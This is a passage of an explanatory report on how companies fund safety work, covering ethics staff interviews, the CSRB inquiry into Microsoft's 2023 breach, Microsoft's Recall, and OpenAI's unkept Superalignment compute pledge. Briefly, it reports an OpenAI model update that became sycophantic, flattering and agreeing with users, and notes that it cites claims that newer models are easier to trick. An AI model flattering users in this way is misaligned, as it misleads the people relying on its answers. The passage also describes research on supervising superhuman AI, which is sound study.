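Staff had no formal authority, so they relied on persuasion. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues found out who had the most influence in a product team before presenting results to it. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. A director at a large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

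Ethics workers can easily lose this kind of influence when managers change. The same intern had three managers in three months and could not find out which projects earlier employees had tried. When a company reorganises, an ethics worker may have to win over a new product manager halfway through a project, and the previous manager's promises may no longer count. Some staff also feared for their careers. One left his company because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem just before a launch, with nothing to protect him if he reported it.

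Widder and colleagues show that the outcome also depends on what the engineer wants to change. An engineer who reported an error in a safety simulation for construction cranes got an enthusiastic response and a large investigation, since recent accidents had made everyone nervous. An engineer who suggested making virtual-reality software usable with one hand was told that nobody had asked for it. Another, at a payday lender, objected to the business itself and saw no point in saying so. Privacy was among the most common concerns, and one respondent's company collected customers' locations although its product did not use them. To end that practice, the company would have to give up data as well as spend money, so engineers who object to it are probably less likely to succeed than those who ask for a bug to be fixed. Engineers who depended on their salary, or on their employer for a visa,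 had less power to insist.

### What later studies confirm and change

Companies have since made responsible-AI work more formal. A review by Deng and colleagues of research up to August 2025 found more dedicated jobs and regular fairness tests in studies published from 2023 onwards. Some employees' performance targets now include documentation, which partly answers the complaint about metrics. The review also describes a study by Vaast, who in 2023 returned to 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020. They saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Vaast spoke to the same people both times, so the difference isn't due to a change in participants, although their own careers had also moved on.

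Deadlines have changed much less. Deng and colleagues cite interviews by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025) in which practitioners still blamed shallow tests on unreasonable time limits. Many of Smith's interviewees, who worked on fairness, already had established test procedures but lacked the time to follow them properly. In other recent studies, attempts to bring outside experts into model evaluation failed because the budget was too small or the experts were unavailable when needed.

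Generative AI has made some aspects of fairness harder to measure again. Testers can check a system that approves or rejects loans by comparing approval rates between groups. But a chatbot can give almost any answer, and practitioners told researchers that they struggled even to define a fair one.

This work may still get more support at large companies than at small ones. Deng and colleagues report that start-ups find it harder to secure support because they are fighting to survive and have no dedicated teams. Customer demand can help at companies of either size. In two of the reviewed studies, work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers visibly asked for it, which suggests that safety work gets more support when a product manager can connect it to a sale.

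All of these studies predate the break-ins of summer 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that those incidents alarmed many researchers at AI companies. AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect AI employees who speak up, has invited staff at six frontier developers to complete an anonymous survey about barriers to raising concerns and how companies evaluate those concerns, and it plans to publish a report. The survey could show whether employees can object to a launch, but its announced topics do not include budgets.

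### Products, research and safety checks in 2025

In May 2025, CNBC published interviews with more than a dozen AI professionals in Silicon Valley. They described a shift at frontier developers from research to products that earn revenue, with shorter development schedules and less room for safety checks. Some were former employees with direct knowledge of these decisions, and some spoke anonymously because they had no permission to talk to the press.

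The most detailed account concerned Meta's Fundamental AI Research unit (FAIR). People familiar with the matter said the group that builds Meta's AI products had been drawing computing resources and staff away from FAIR. Meta had also cut the job of a director who helped oversee the team managing FAIR's computing resources. This is strong evidence that products can displace research, but weaker evidence about safety, because FAIR was a general research unit. Meta told CNBC that it remained strongly committed to FAIR, and FAIR's departing head said the unit still had support.

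Two other examples concern safety more directly. Google released Gemini 2.5 without a model card, which describes a model's limits and dangers, and took weeks to supply one. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off", and later wrote that this had been "the wrong call". OpenAI had paid for those tests and received the warning in time, but overruled the testers.

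CNBC also quoted CalypsoAI's technology chief, who said newer models were easier to trick into harmful answers. His company sells safety and security audits, so he has a business interest in such warnings, like the sponsors of the security surveys.

### How budgets can grow while safety work goes short

The two sets of reports can both be accurate, partly because they describe different work. When a bank's security officer buys better cloud protection, that counts as a growing budget in BCG's survey, but it doesn't help a responsible-AI employee at a technology company who can't get two weeks to test a model. Even within one company, the security budget may grow while the team that tests models for dangerous behaviour, in another department, gets none of the increase.

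Safety spending can also grow more slowly than the work it has to cover. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on protecting 20 AI systems, or $500,000 for each. The next year it raises the budget by 12 percent, the top of BCG's range, but its product teams build ten more systems. The $11.2 million budget now provides about $373,000 per system, roughly a quarter less than before. If product spending rose by 40 percent in the same year, safety's share of the company's spending also fell. The security officer could accurately report one of the largest budget increases in years even as engineers accurately report having less time for each system.

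Timing can also keep a safety budget from helping a product before launch. If a company approves $2 million for testers in January but needs six months to hire and train them, they can't start until July. A product that launches in March gets none of their work, although the money appears in that year's budget. The testers may then spend the autumn fixing problems that would have been cheaper to fix in February.

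Companies may also be spending the money on the wrong things. Respondents to Exabeam's survey reported that more of their security spending was going to technology and less to staff. The understaffed teams in Deng and colleagues' review needed engineers, designers and policy specialists. Companies with monitoring tools still need people to read the alerts, attend design meetings and persuade product managers to wait.

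### Who answers and who stays silent

Surveys and interviews both leave out people whose answers might change the findings. A survey of security officers reaches those who still have the job and a budget to describe, so it misses companies that never hired one and may miss officers who resigned after a cut. Officers may also prefer to report budget growth because it reflects well on their standing in the company. BCG and Exabeam asked partly about plans, which companies can still change after a bad quarter.

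The interview studies have more obvious gaps. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Some of those who declined may have had worse experiences than anyone in the study, while others may have been content and seen no reason to spend an hour talking about obstacles. Widder and colleagues sought out engineers with ethical concerns and say their results can't show how common such concerns are. In a separate 2024 survey of 421 developers by the research firm RIWI, more than half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company (IT Brew, 2026). Regret about a project is much broader than a refused safety request, so that figure can't show how common such refusals are.

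Even a representative set of complaints would not prove that companies spend too little, because a company that follows the Gordon–Loeb model also refuses some security requests. Specialists see the remaining dangers in their own area but may not see what the engineers they request could achieve elsewhere. Their accounts are most useful when they describe how the company decided: whether anyone estimated the harm, whether the review came early enough to change the product, and whether the person who accepted the risk also had a launch target to meet.

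## What an official inquiry found about security priorities at Microsoft

After Chinese hackers read the email of senior US officials in 2023, a federal review board spent seven months examining how Microsoft had ranked security against its other work. Staff accounts of refused requests usually give only one side, and employers rarely open their records, but Microsoft had to answer the board's questions. The inquiry covered cloud services, not AI models, but the security policy Microsoft adopted afterwards soon conflicted with one of its own AI products.

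### The stolen key

When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a digital pass that identifies the user to other systems. It signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who steals the key can forge tokens for other people. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a key dating from 2016. The key should have worked only for consumer email, but it also worked for Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, because of a flaw in how that service checked tokens.

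The hackers entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Their targets included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. According to the report, Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but still does not know how the hackers got the key.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in. Its staff noticed odd activity on 15 June 2023, and an alert they had written went off the next day. The alert relied on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. When the Commerce Department asked for records of earlier activity, Microsoft could not supply full logs because it had not collected them for customers without the licence. By charging extra for this security feature, Microsoft left customers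 who didn't pay with much less chance of detecting the theft.

### How the Review Board worked

The secretary of homeland security announced the review in August 2023. *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)*, a page by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes the Board as an advisory body of government and private-sector members. The Board gathered information from 20 organisations and individual experts, including victims, investigators and other large cloud providers. Microsoft gave briefings and written answers, and the Board said the company had cooperated fully.

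The interviews with Google, Amazon and Oracle were especially useful because they let the Board point to competitors that had already taken precautions that would have prevented the breach. This helped show that Microsoft could reasonably have taken them too, which is harder than identifying them after the fact.

### The decisions it criticised

Cloud providers replace their signing keys regularly, a practice called rotation, so that a stolen key soon stops working. Microsoft had automated this for its business customers but still rotated consumer keys by hand. In 2021 a manual rotation led to a major outage, and Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert for aging keys. The 2016 key was due for retirement in March 2021 but remained valid until June 2023.

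The Cyber Safety Review Board objected that Microsoft completely stopped rotating keys after the procedure caused an outage, and didn't give priority to the automated replacement. Pausing a procedure for a few weeks after an outage can be sensible. An outage costs customers money the same day, and everybody knows who caused it, but an ageing key causes no trouble until someone steals it. The Board concluded that the stolen key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating keys, finished the automation or set up an alert.

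The Board also criticised Microsoft for leaving its old identity system largely as it was. Investigators had linked Storm-0558 to attacks on Google in 2009 and on the security firm RSA in 2011, both aimed at login systems. Google responded by recording the credentials it issued wherever possible, so it could recognise forgeries. Amazon tied each signed request to one specific action. Each practice the Board recommended was already used by at least one major provider, so the practices were feasible, though no single competitor had necessarily adopted them all.

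Microsoft also bought Affirmed Networks, a telecommunications software company, in 2020 and gave an Affirmed engineer access to its corporate network from a device that hackers had already compromised. Storm-0558 was inside that network from April to August 2021. Microsoft suspects this intrusion is connected to the stolen key but has no direct evidence.

Microsoft was also slow to correct a false public explanation of the hack. In September 2023 it wrote that the hackers had probably taken the key from a crash dump, a file saved when a system fails. It soon realised it had found no crash dump containing the key, and told the Board so in November. It corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft had called the errors "not material", but customers were relying on the post to decide whether the vulnerability had been fixed and how much more protection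 they needed.

The Board inferred from these decisions, and from a separate Russian intrusion disclosed in January 2024, that Microsoft had a corporate culture that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". It contrasted this with a 2002 email in which Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told staff to choose security over new features. The Board said the company had drifted from that principle, much as Rasmussen would have expected.

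The report gives no figure for Microsoft's security budget and identifies no funding request that a manager turned down. It bases its finding about investment on work that competitors had done and Microsoft had not. This is good evidence that Microsoft gave some important projects too low a priority, but it doesn't show whether the company's total security spending was low, because a large budget could have gone to other things, including the security products that Microsoft sells. The company did not contest the findings. In prepared testimony to Congress, its president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, according to the radio station WFDD.

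### Andrew Harris's warning

In June 2024 ProPublica reported how one security request had failed inside Microsoft years earlier. Andrew Harris, an engineer who investigated attacks on important customers, had found a weakness in Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS). Customers ran this program on their own servers to let staff log in once for both office systems and the cloud. A hacker who broke into the server could copy its signing key and forge tokens for any user, leaving almost no trace.

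Harris says he reported this to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported flaws the company should fix. Its staff replied that a hacker would first need control of a customer's server, so the attack did not cross a "security boundary", a term that had no formal definition at the time. He then proposed to the managers of Microsoft's login products that, as a temporary remedy, they tell customers to turn off the single login.

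Harris says that Mark Morowczynski, one of the managers, objected that a public warning would alert attackers, and that the remedy would disrupt federal employees, who had to log in with smart cards, and could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract. Harris says the team also worried about losing an advantage over Okta, a competitor whose customers had to log in twice. He recalls Morowczynski calling the refusal "a business decision, not a technical one".

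Harris left in August 2020. Four months later, the SolarWinds attack became public. Russian hackers had entered many organisations through updates to another company's software, and they used the AD FS weakness to take data from some victims, including federal agencies. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the single login.

The evidence is much better for some parts of this account than for others.

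| Part of the account | Support beyond Harris's own memory |
|---|---|
| He raised the flaw inside Microsoft | A former boss says he referred Harris to the response center, and a colleague worked through the attack with him |
| The product team would not act | Three former colleagues, speaking anonymously, remember his complaints at the time |
| A customer could use his remedy | A New York Police Department official confirms discussing the flaw with him and taking steps against it |
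| He warned people before SolarWinds | A 2019 post on LinkedIn, worded discreetly |
| Managers refused in order to protect the Pentagon contract and the advantage over Okta | None for the motive, though other former employees agree that Nadella considered the contract vital |

The evidence for a commercial motive therefore depends on Harris's memory of conversations years earlier. He now works for CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft. But Morowczynski did not return calls, and Microsoft did not dispute the details. The company said its assessment had "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus".

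Some evidence supports that defence. The security firm CyberArk published the same weakness in 2017, and when it first described the attack to a group of researchers from several companies, they were unimpressed. Smith told Congress that hackers had used the technique in only 15 percent, or about nine, of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by early 2021, but acknowledged that there were other victims. A reasonable engineer might have ranked the flaw below others in 2017. The defence is less convincing for later years, because Harris says he learned in 2018 that forged tokens could also defeat additional login checks, and the security company Mandiant demonstrated the attack publicly in 2019.

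Several former employees other than Harris described to ProPublica the incentives behind such decisions. The response center was understaffed and received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month. Product managers' pay depended on releasing new features. Nate Warfield, who worked at the center for four years, said that people in the Azure cloud division were promoted for launching something new, not for fixing security bugs. This closely resembles the situation in Holmström and Milgrom's model of incentives.

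### The instruction to choose security

Microsoft started a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. In May 2024, a month after the Board released its report, chief executive Satya Nadella told employees that if security conflicted with another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security".

No company can follow that instruction literally, because there is always another weakness to fix, and a company that waited to fix them all would never ship a product. It could still change decisions if managers were given more engineers, lost pay for poor security or were allowed to miss a launch date.

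Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months to the programme. That is about 31,000 years of work, or roughly $12.5 billion at the $400,000 a year per engineer assumed for the voice assistant. A February release from Microsoft's Portuguese office gave the equivalent of 35,000 engineers (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft decided which work to count and has not said how much of it engineers would have done anyway. The total could include ordinary maintenance, such as updating an old server.

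The Board had also recommended that Microsoft consider giving security improvements priority over new cloud features for a time, so that the two would not compete for resources. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects the company's description of the programme as the largest security engineering effort in history. It points out that Microsoft kept developing its main software platforms during the programme, whereas it had halted that work after Gates's instruction in 2002.

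Cyber Security News' *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative* reports that every Microsoft employee now has a security priority tied to performance reviews, which partly addresses Warfield's complaint. According to the technology news site GeekWire, the company also used security as one measure in setting executive pay for the first time in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. Nadella's cash bonus that year was $9.56 million, up from $5.2 million the year before, when he had asked for a reduction.

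Satya Nadella's bonus was about a tenth of the $96.4 million he received in total. If security affects only the bonus, and is one of several goals that determine it, a bad year for security might cost him a few percent of his pay. His total pay fell to $90.6 million the following year, but Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* attributes the missed part of the bonus to falling revenue at Xbox, Microsoft's games division.

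### Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024, less than three weeks after Nadella's instruction. The feature would take a screenshot every few seconds on a new type of Windows computer and use AI to let users search everything they had seen. It was due on 18 June.

Security researchers, including former Microsoft employee Kevin Beaumont, found that Recall stored the text from these screenshots in a database that malicious software could read once the user had logged in. A thief who got into the computer could take months of messages and bank details at once. On 7 June Microsoft promised to leave Recall off unless the user turned it on, to encrypt the database, and to require a face, fingerprint or PIN check before anyone could open it. Six days later it withdrew the feature from the launch.

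Microsoft gave test users a redesigned Recall in November 2024 and began general release in April 2025, about ten months late. The new version processed screenshots in an isolated part of the computer and was designed to filter out passwords and card numbers. Users could also remove it from Windows.

Nadella's instruction did not stop Microsoft from announcing Recall in its original form. Engineers had designed most of the feature before May 2024, so this doesn't show that they ignored him, but anyone applying the instruction at launch review could have asked for encryption and an extra login check before 20 May. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft's security staff objected and were overruled, or saw the design too late. After outsiders found the problem, the company accepted a long delay to one of its most heavily advertised features. The delay cost less than it might have because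 the new computers went on sale on time without Recall.

### Results through 2026

Microsoft fixed the specific weakness behind the 2023 intrusion fairly quickly. In September 2024, it reported that it was rotating its signing keys automatically and keeping them in dedicated hardware. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) lists broader progress by July 2026. Phishing-resistant login checks covered 99.97 percent of user-device combinations, and the company had removed 1.4 million unused apps and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources. Its default settings stopped 83 percent of its software-building systems from fetching components from unapproved sources.

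The programme is far from finished. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) counts three objectives that had reached their target, three close to completion and twelve with significant progress. THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) put the total at 28 objectives in April 2025. If Microsoft has kept the same list, ten objectives are in none of these groups.

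All of these figures come from Microsoft, and they measure precautions rather than break-ins. The company could remove a million unused apps and still lose data through a flaw in one that it kept. In July 2025 hackers broke into organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. Microsoft acknowledged that its update earlier that month had only partly fixed the flaws the hackers used. The programme may have prevented other break-ins, so this incident can't show that it failed, but it does show that customers still depended on Microsoft to fix known flaws thoroughly.

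Payments to outside researchers who report flaws are also hard to interpret. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 people in the latest year, compared with $17 million to 344 the year before. The company had widened the program to cover more products, so the rise doesn't show whether its software became safer. The average payment per person fell from about $49,000 to $36,000.

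Critics doubt that Microsoft will keep prioritising security. In February 2026 the company replaced its security chief, Charlie Bell, with Hayete Gallot, a former Microsoft executive who had been running customer experience at Google Cloud. Bell moved to a programme on engineering quality, according to Redmond Magazine's *Gallot Returns to Microsoft to Lead Security* (2026). *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future* (Uren, 2026) argues that Nadella's announcement focused on sales of security products and left out the security of Microsoft's own products. Uren believes the company took security seriously only while the government was pressing it, and notes that the Trump administration has since disbanded the Review Board.

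Uren infers a lot from one appointment and one memo. Five months later, under the new chief, Microsoft published its progress report and was still setting targets, including moving critical products to quantum-resistant encryption by 2029, so the programme had survived. A better test of its priority would be whether managers still delay profitable launches for security when no outside researcher has embarrassed them, but Microsoft's reports don't list such decisions.

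### What an inquiry can establish

Microsoft answered the Cyber Safety Review Board's written questions and briefed it on an unfinished investigation, whereas ProPublica could not get interviews with the managers Harris named. Microsoft admitted to the Board that one of its public statements was wrong, and corrected it after the Board kept asking. The Board also heard from competitors how they protected their own keys, so its criticism did not depend on a former employee's view of what Microsoft should have done.

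ProPublica found out more about motives than the Board did. The Board's report doesn't name the managers who stopped the key rotation or explain which projects took priority over automating it. Former employees could tell ProPublica how promotions worked and what a manager had told them in private, although they might misremember or hold a grudge.

Neither source can show how often large companies make such choices, because both cases drew attention only after a breach. Suppose ten companies had stopped rotating their keys in 2021 and only one had lost a key. An inquiry into that company would have produced much the same report whether or not the other nine had also stopped.

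Estimating a rate would require examining companies that had not suffered a breach as well as those that had. The Board recommended something similar for cloud security. It asked CISA to check every year which protections the major providers to the US government were using and to publish the results, including the name of any company that refused to answer.

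## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known promise of a safety share, publicly committing a fifth of its compute to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Outsiders know much less about this promise than the Review Board learned about Microsoft. Within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team it created for the research, and people who knew the team's work said the team had received far less than a fifth. OpenAI says it is keeping the promise. Both sides could be right, because the promise didn't make clear how much compute it covered, when OpenAI would supply it or which staff would use it.

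### The terms of July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. Developers rely on people to judge a model's answers during training, and OpenAI expected this to fail once models were too capable for people to supervise reliably. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as good as a human one and then run it on vast amounts of compute, so the plan depended on chips more than most safety research does.

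OpenAI promised in the announcement that, over the following four years, it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had already secured to aligning superintelligence. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined the new team, so some of the promised compute may only have replaced what those researchers were already using.

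The pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. That may include chips it had ordered or reserved but not yet received, and the company gave no total. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Elizabeth Warren lists deals to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, $300 billion from Oracle and at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia. OpenAI made these deals more than two years after the pledge, so none of that compute counts towards the 20 percent. Readers could easily miss this limit. The South China Morning Post, for example, left out "to date" in its summary, and its headline referred to a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

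The pledge ends in July 2027 but sets no yearly amounts. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team who said that nobody had told the team how to count the 20 percent. The promise could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

It is also unclear who was supposed to get the compute. The announcement opens by introducing the new team and dedicating the compute "to this effort", which suggests that the team would receive it. But further down, OpenAI calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and expects many other teams to contribute. OpenAI also says the new team's work adds to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

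### The pledge in numbers

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. A fifth of that is 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. Suppose also that all its chips supply 100 units in the first year and three times as much in each following year. This growth rate is illustrative, since OpenAI has not published the real amounts.

| Reading of the pledge | Units for safety in years 1 to 4 | Share of each year's compute |
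|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 amount, spread evenly | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5%, 1.7%, 0.6%, 0.2% |
| A fifth of the 2023 amount, mostly in the last year | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 1%, 0.3%, 0.1%, 0.6% |
| A fifth of the 2023 amount every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20%, 6.7%, 2.2%, 0.7% |
| A fifth of all compute every year | 20, 60, 180, 540 | 20% throughout |

Safety research would get 800 units of compute under the most generous reading of the pledge and 20 under the least generous. Those 20 units are 0.5 percent of the 4,000 that OpenAI would have used over the four years. If OpenAI's compute only doubled each year, spreading the pledged compute evenly over that period would still shrink safety's share from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent.

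Delay also makes the promise easier to keep. In the fourth year of this example, OpenAI could supply all 20 units by giving safety researchers every chip it has for less than three days. The researchers would get the full amount, but too late to make the models trained in the meantime any safer. In Gan's model, safety compute reduces danger most when it comes early, so waiting four years would waste much of its value.

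### Refused requests for chips

OpenAI's managers reviewed each research team's compute budget every quarter. Between reviews, a team could ask for "flex" compute, which meant extra chips for new projects. About six unnamed people told Kahn that the Superalignment team's regular budget was far below the promised 20 percent and that managers routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

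In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully controlled a stronger one. But one source said the shortage of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

By these accounts, OpenAI never reserved the promised share of computing power for the team. The team had to compete for chips like any other, and the public pledge seems to have helped it little.

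OpenAI is short of chips for its products too, so a refused request doesn't prove that managers valued safety less than other work. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, quotes Brockman as saying in April 2026 that the company wouldn't have enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. It had already given up video generation. But OpenAI had not publicly promised those projects a fifth of its chips, and a company would make such a promise to a safety team because it expects chips to be scarce.

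Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power became worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him after a staff revolt. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work. The sources said he had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source, however, said the shortage had existed from the start.

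If most of the sources are right, the team's computing power depended on one executive's standing, much as the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed depended on friendly managers. The other source's account would mean that even the chief scientist couldn't get OpenAI to budget for the computing power it had promised.

### Leike's resignation and the end of the team

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. On 17 May Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. At least six other safety researchers had left OpenAI in the preceding months.

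OpenAI said it had moved the researchers from a separate team into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered the change defensible but thought critics had good reason to doubt that it would give safety enough priority. Researchers who work beside the people building a model can hear about design decisions early, but they may also answer to managers whose success depends on the next release. Holmström and Milgrom's theory favours separate teams for work that is hard to measure. The change also made the pledge harder to check, because there was no longer a single team's budget to compare with the promised amount.

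Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person), testified about these changes in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to the Mendocino Voice (2026), she said that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on commercial products while she worked there. The Voice also reported that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would disband both her team and Superalignment. The date for Superalignment is probably wrong, since Kahn reported its end within days of Leike's departure in May. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that commercial AI needed large amounts of compute, but said the company's mission did not necessarily need it. The Superalignment plan, however, did need large amounts of compute.

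According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. If this is a share of the compute secured by July 2023, the team got 1 or 2 of the 100 units in the example, while an even schedule would have given it about 4 during its ten months. The shortfall would be larger if the percentage counts chips instead of the calculations they can perform, because older chips perform fewer.

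The figure is also close to the early years of the slowest schedule that Kahn's source mentioned, which started at 1 to 2 percent a year and left most of the computing power for the fourth year. OpenAI could therefore have given the team this little without yet breaking the literal terms of its pledge. But OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, so the team could not have received the rest.

### OpenAI's answer to the Senate

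On 22 July 2024, five US senators asked in a letter whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on AI safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). Their wording was broader than OpenAI's original pledge because it left out superintelligence and the July 2023 limit. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would keep its promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He added that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team. Altman made the same claim in a post that NDTV reproduced, promising at least 20 percent for "safety efforts across the entire company". He didn't mention that the pledge was for 20 percent of the compute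 OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so a reader could take his post as a promise of a fifth of all OpenAI's compute.

The 2023 announcement partly supports this answer. It said that many teams would contribute, so OpenAI could have given some of the compute to researchers outside Superalignment. But it limited the compute to aligning superintelligence and treated the safety of current models as separate, existing work. The text best fits the reading that any team could use the compute, provided it worked on aligning superintelligence.

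Under the broader reading, OpenAI could fulfil its pledge without devoting any more compute to safety or running any new experiments on superintelligence. Suppose its ordinary safety work on ChatGPT already used 5 units a year in 2023. Over four years, that work would use 20 units, the whole amount pledged. If OpenAI moved even 5 percent of its compute to safety in 2026, as its research chief said it was doing, that would be 135 of the fourth year's 2,700 units in the example, almost seven times the original pledge.

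Tech Brew reports that Altman told the New Yorker OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The company could pledge almost any percentage of its computing power and meet it by counting every project that fits that description.

### Rushed tests and overruled testers

More compute also wouldn't have helped when OpenAI's staff had too little time for tests or its managers went ahead despite the results. In their public reply to Leike in May 2024, Altman and Brockman promised "rigorous testing" and put more emphasis on studying models under development than on theories about future ones. A company that relies mainly on testing for safety has to give testers enough time and act on what they find.

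OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4o, its newest model, only days earlier. By July, some employees were claiming that the company had rushed the safety tests. The senators' letter cited a press report on the subject and asked whether independent experts could examine models before release. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigns for AI safety laws, repeated the employees' claim that the rush had been haphazard. A short test can find obvious faults but may leave staff no time to investigate a strange result or check that a fix works.

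CNBC's interviews suggest that the time pressure continued in 2025. That April, OpenAI released an update despite some expert testers' doubts, and it made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A vague unease is easy to set aside when there is no agreed measure of flattery and the other results look good. OpenAI itself admitted that the release was a mistake, so the evidence that it overruled testers in this case doesn't depend on unnamed sources.

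The evidence about an earlier model, GPT-4 Turbo, is weaker. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But his opinion relied on facts that the lawyers asked him to assume, so his testimony can't show that Altman skipped the review.

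### What departing staff could know

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or the equity they had already earned. OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that the company had never used this clause, that he hadn't known about it and that OpenAI was removing it. The clause gave dissatisfied employees a strong reason to keep quiet, so a lack of public complaints before May 2024 is poor evidence that staff were content with their budgets.

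Members of the Superalignment team could know how many chips they had and which requests managers refused. They were less likely to know how much compute OpenAI had secured in total, how much other teams used for aligning superintelligence, or whether executives planned a large allocation for later. Kahn's account is therefore good evidence that the team was short of compute, which all of the sources agreed on, though they disagreed about when the shortage began. The account is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, because that depends partly on facts the team may not have known.

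The New Yorker's figure adds detail, but the magazine may have spoken to some of the same people as Kahn. Its investigation also drew on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, but he left OpenAI before the pledge, so they can't show how the company carried it out.

Leike had led the team and made his criticism under his own name, which makes him an unusually good witness. In the posts that Kahn quotes, he says the team sometimes struggled for compute, but he doesn't accuse OpenAI of breaking its pledge or say how much compute the team received.

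### Records that would settle the dispute

An auditor would first need OpenAI's list of chips and its cloud contracts as of 5 July 2023 to calculate how much compute 20 percent was. The quarterly budgets and the record of flex requests would show what managers granted and refused. Usage records for each project, including the type of chip, would show how much compute researchers used and how much of it came from old hardware. To keep such records reliably, OpenAI would need a database like the one Dean and Larsen propose.

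The auditor would also need to see how OpenAI defined safety work when it labelled those projects. With the same records, the auditor could calculate separate totals for the Superalignment team, all research on aligning superintelligence, and safety work across the company. Any schedule that executives wrote in 2023 would be especially useful. If they planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, the early refusals might have been consistent with the plan. If they never wrote a schedule, it would be hard to believe they had a serious plan to keep the promise.

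Outside assessors have recently gained some access to OpenAI, though for other purposes. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements the company signed with four organisations on 16 November 2026. The organisations can see models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to researchers, but the access OpenAI describes doesn't include compute budgets. Zvi also argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

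One of the four, Apollo Research, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can verify it independently. Under such a rule, if employees told an assessor that OpenAI had refused requests for chips, the assessor would need the budget records to report the refusals without OpenAI's confirmation.

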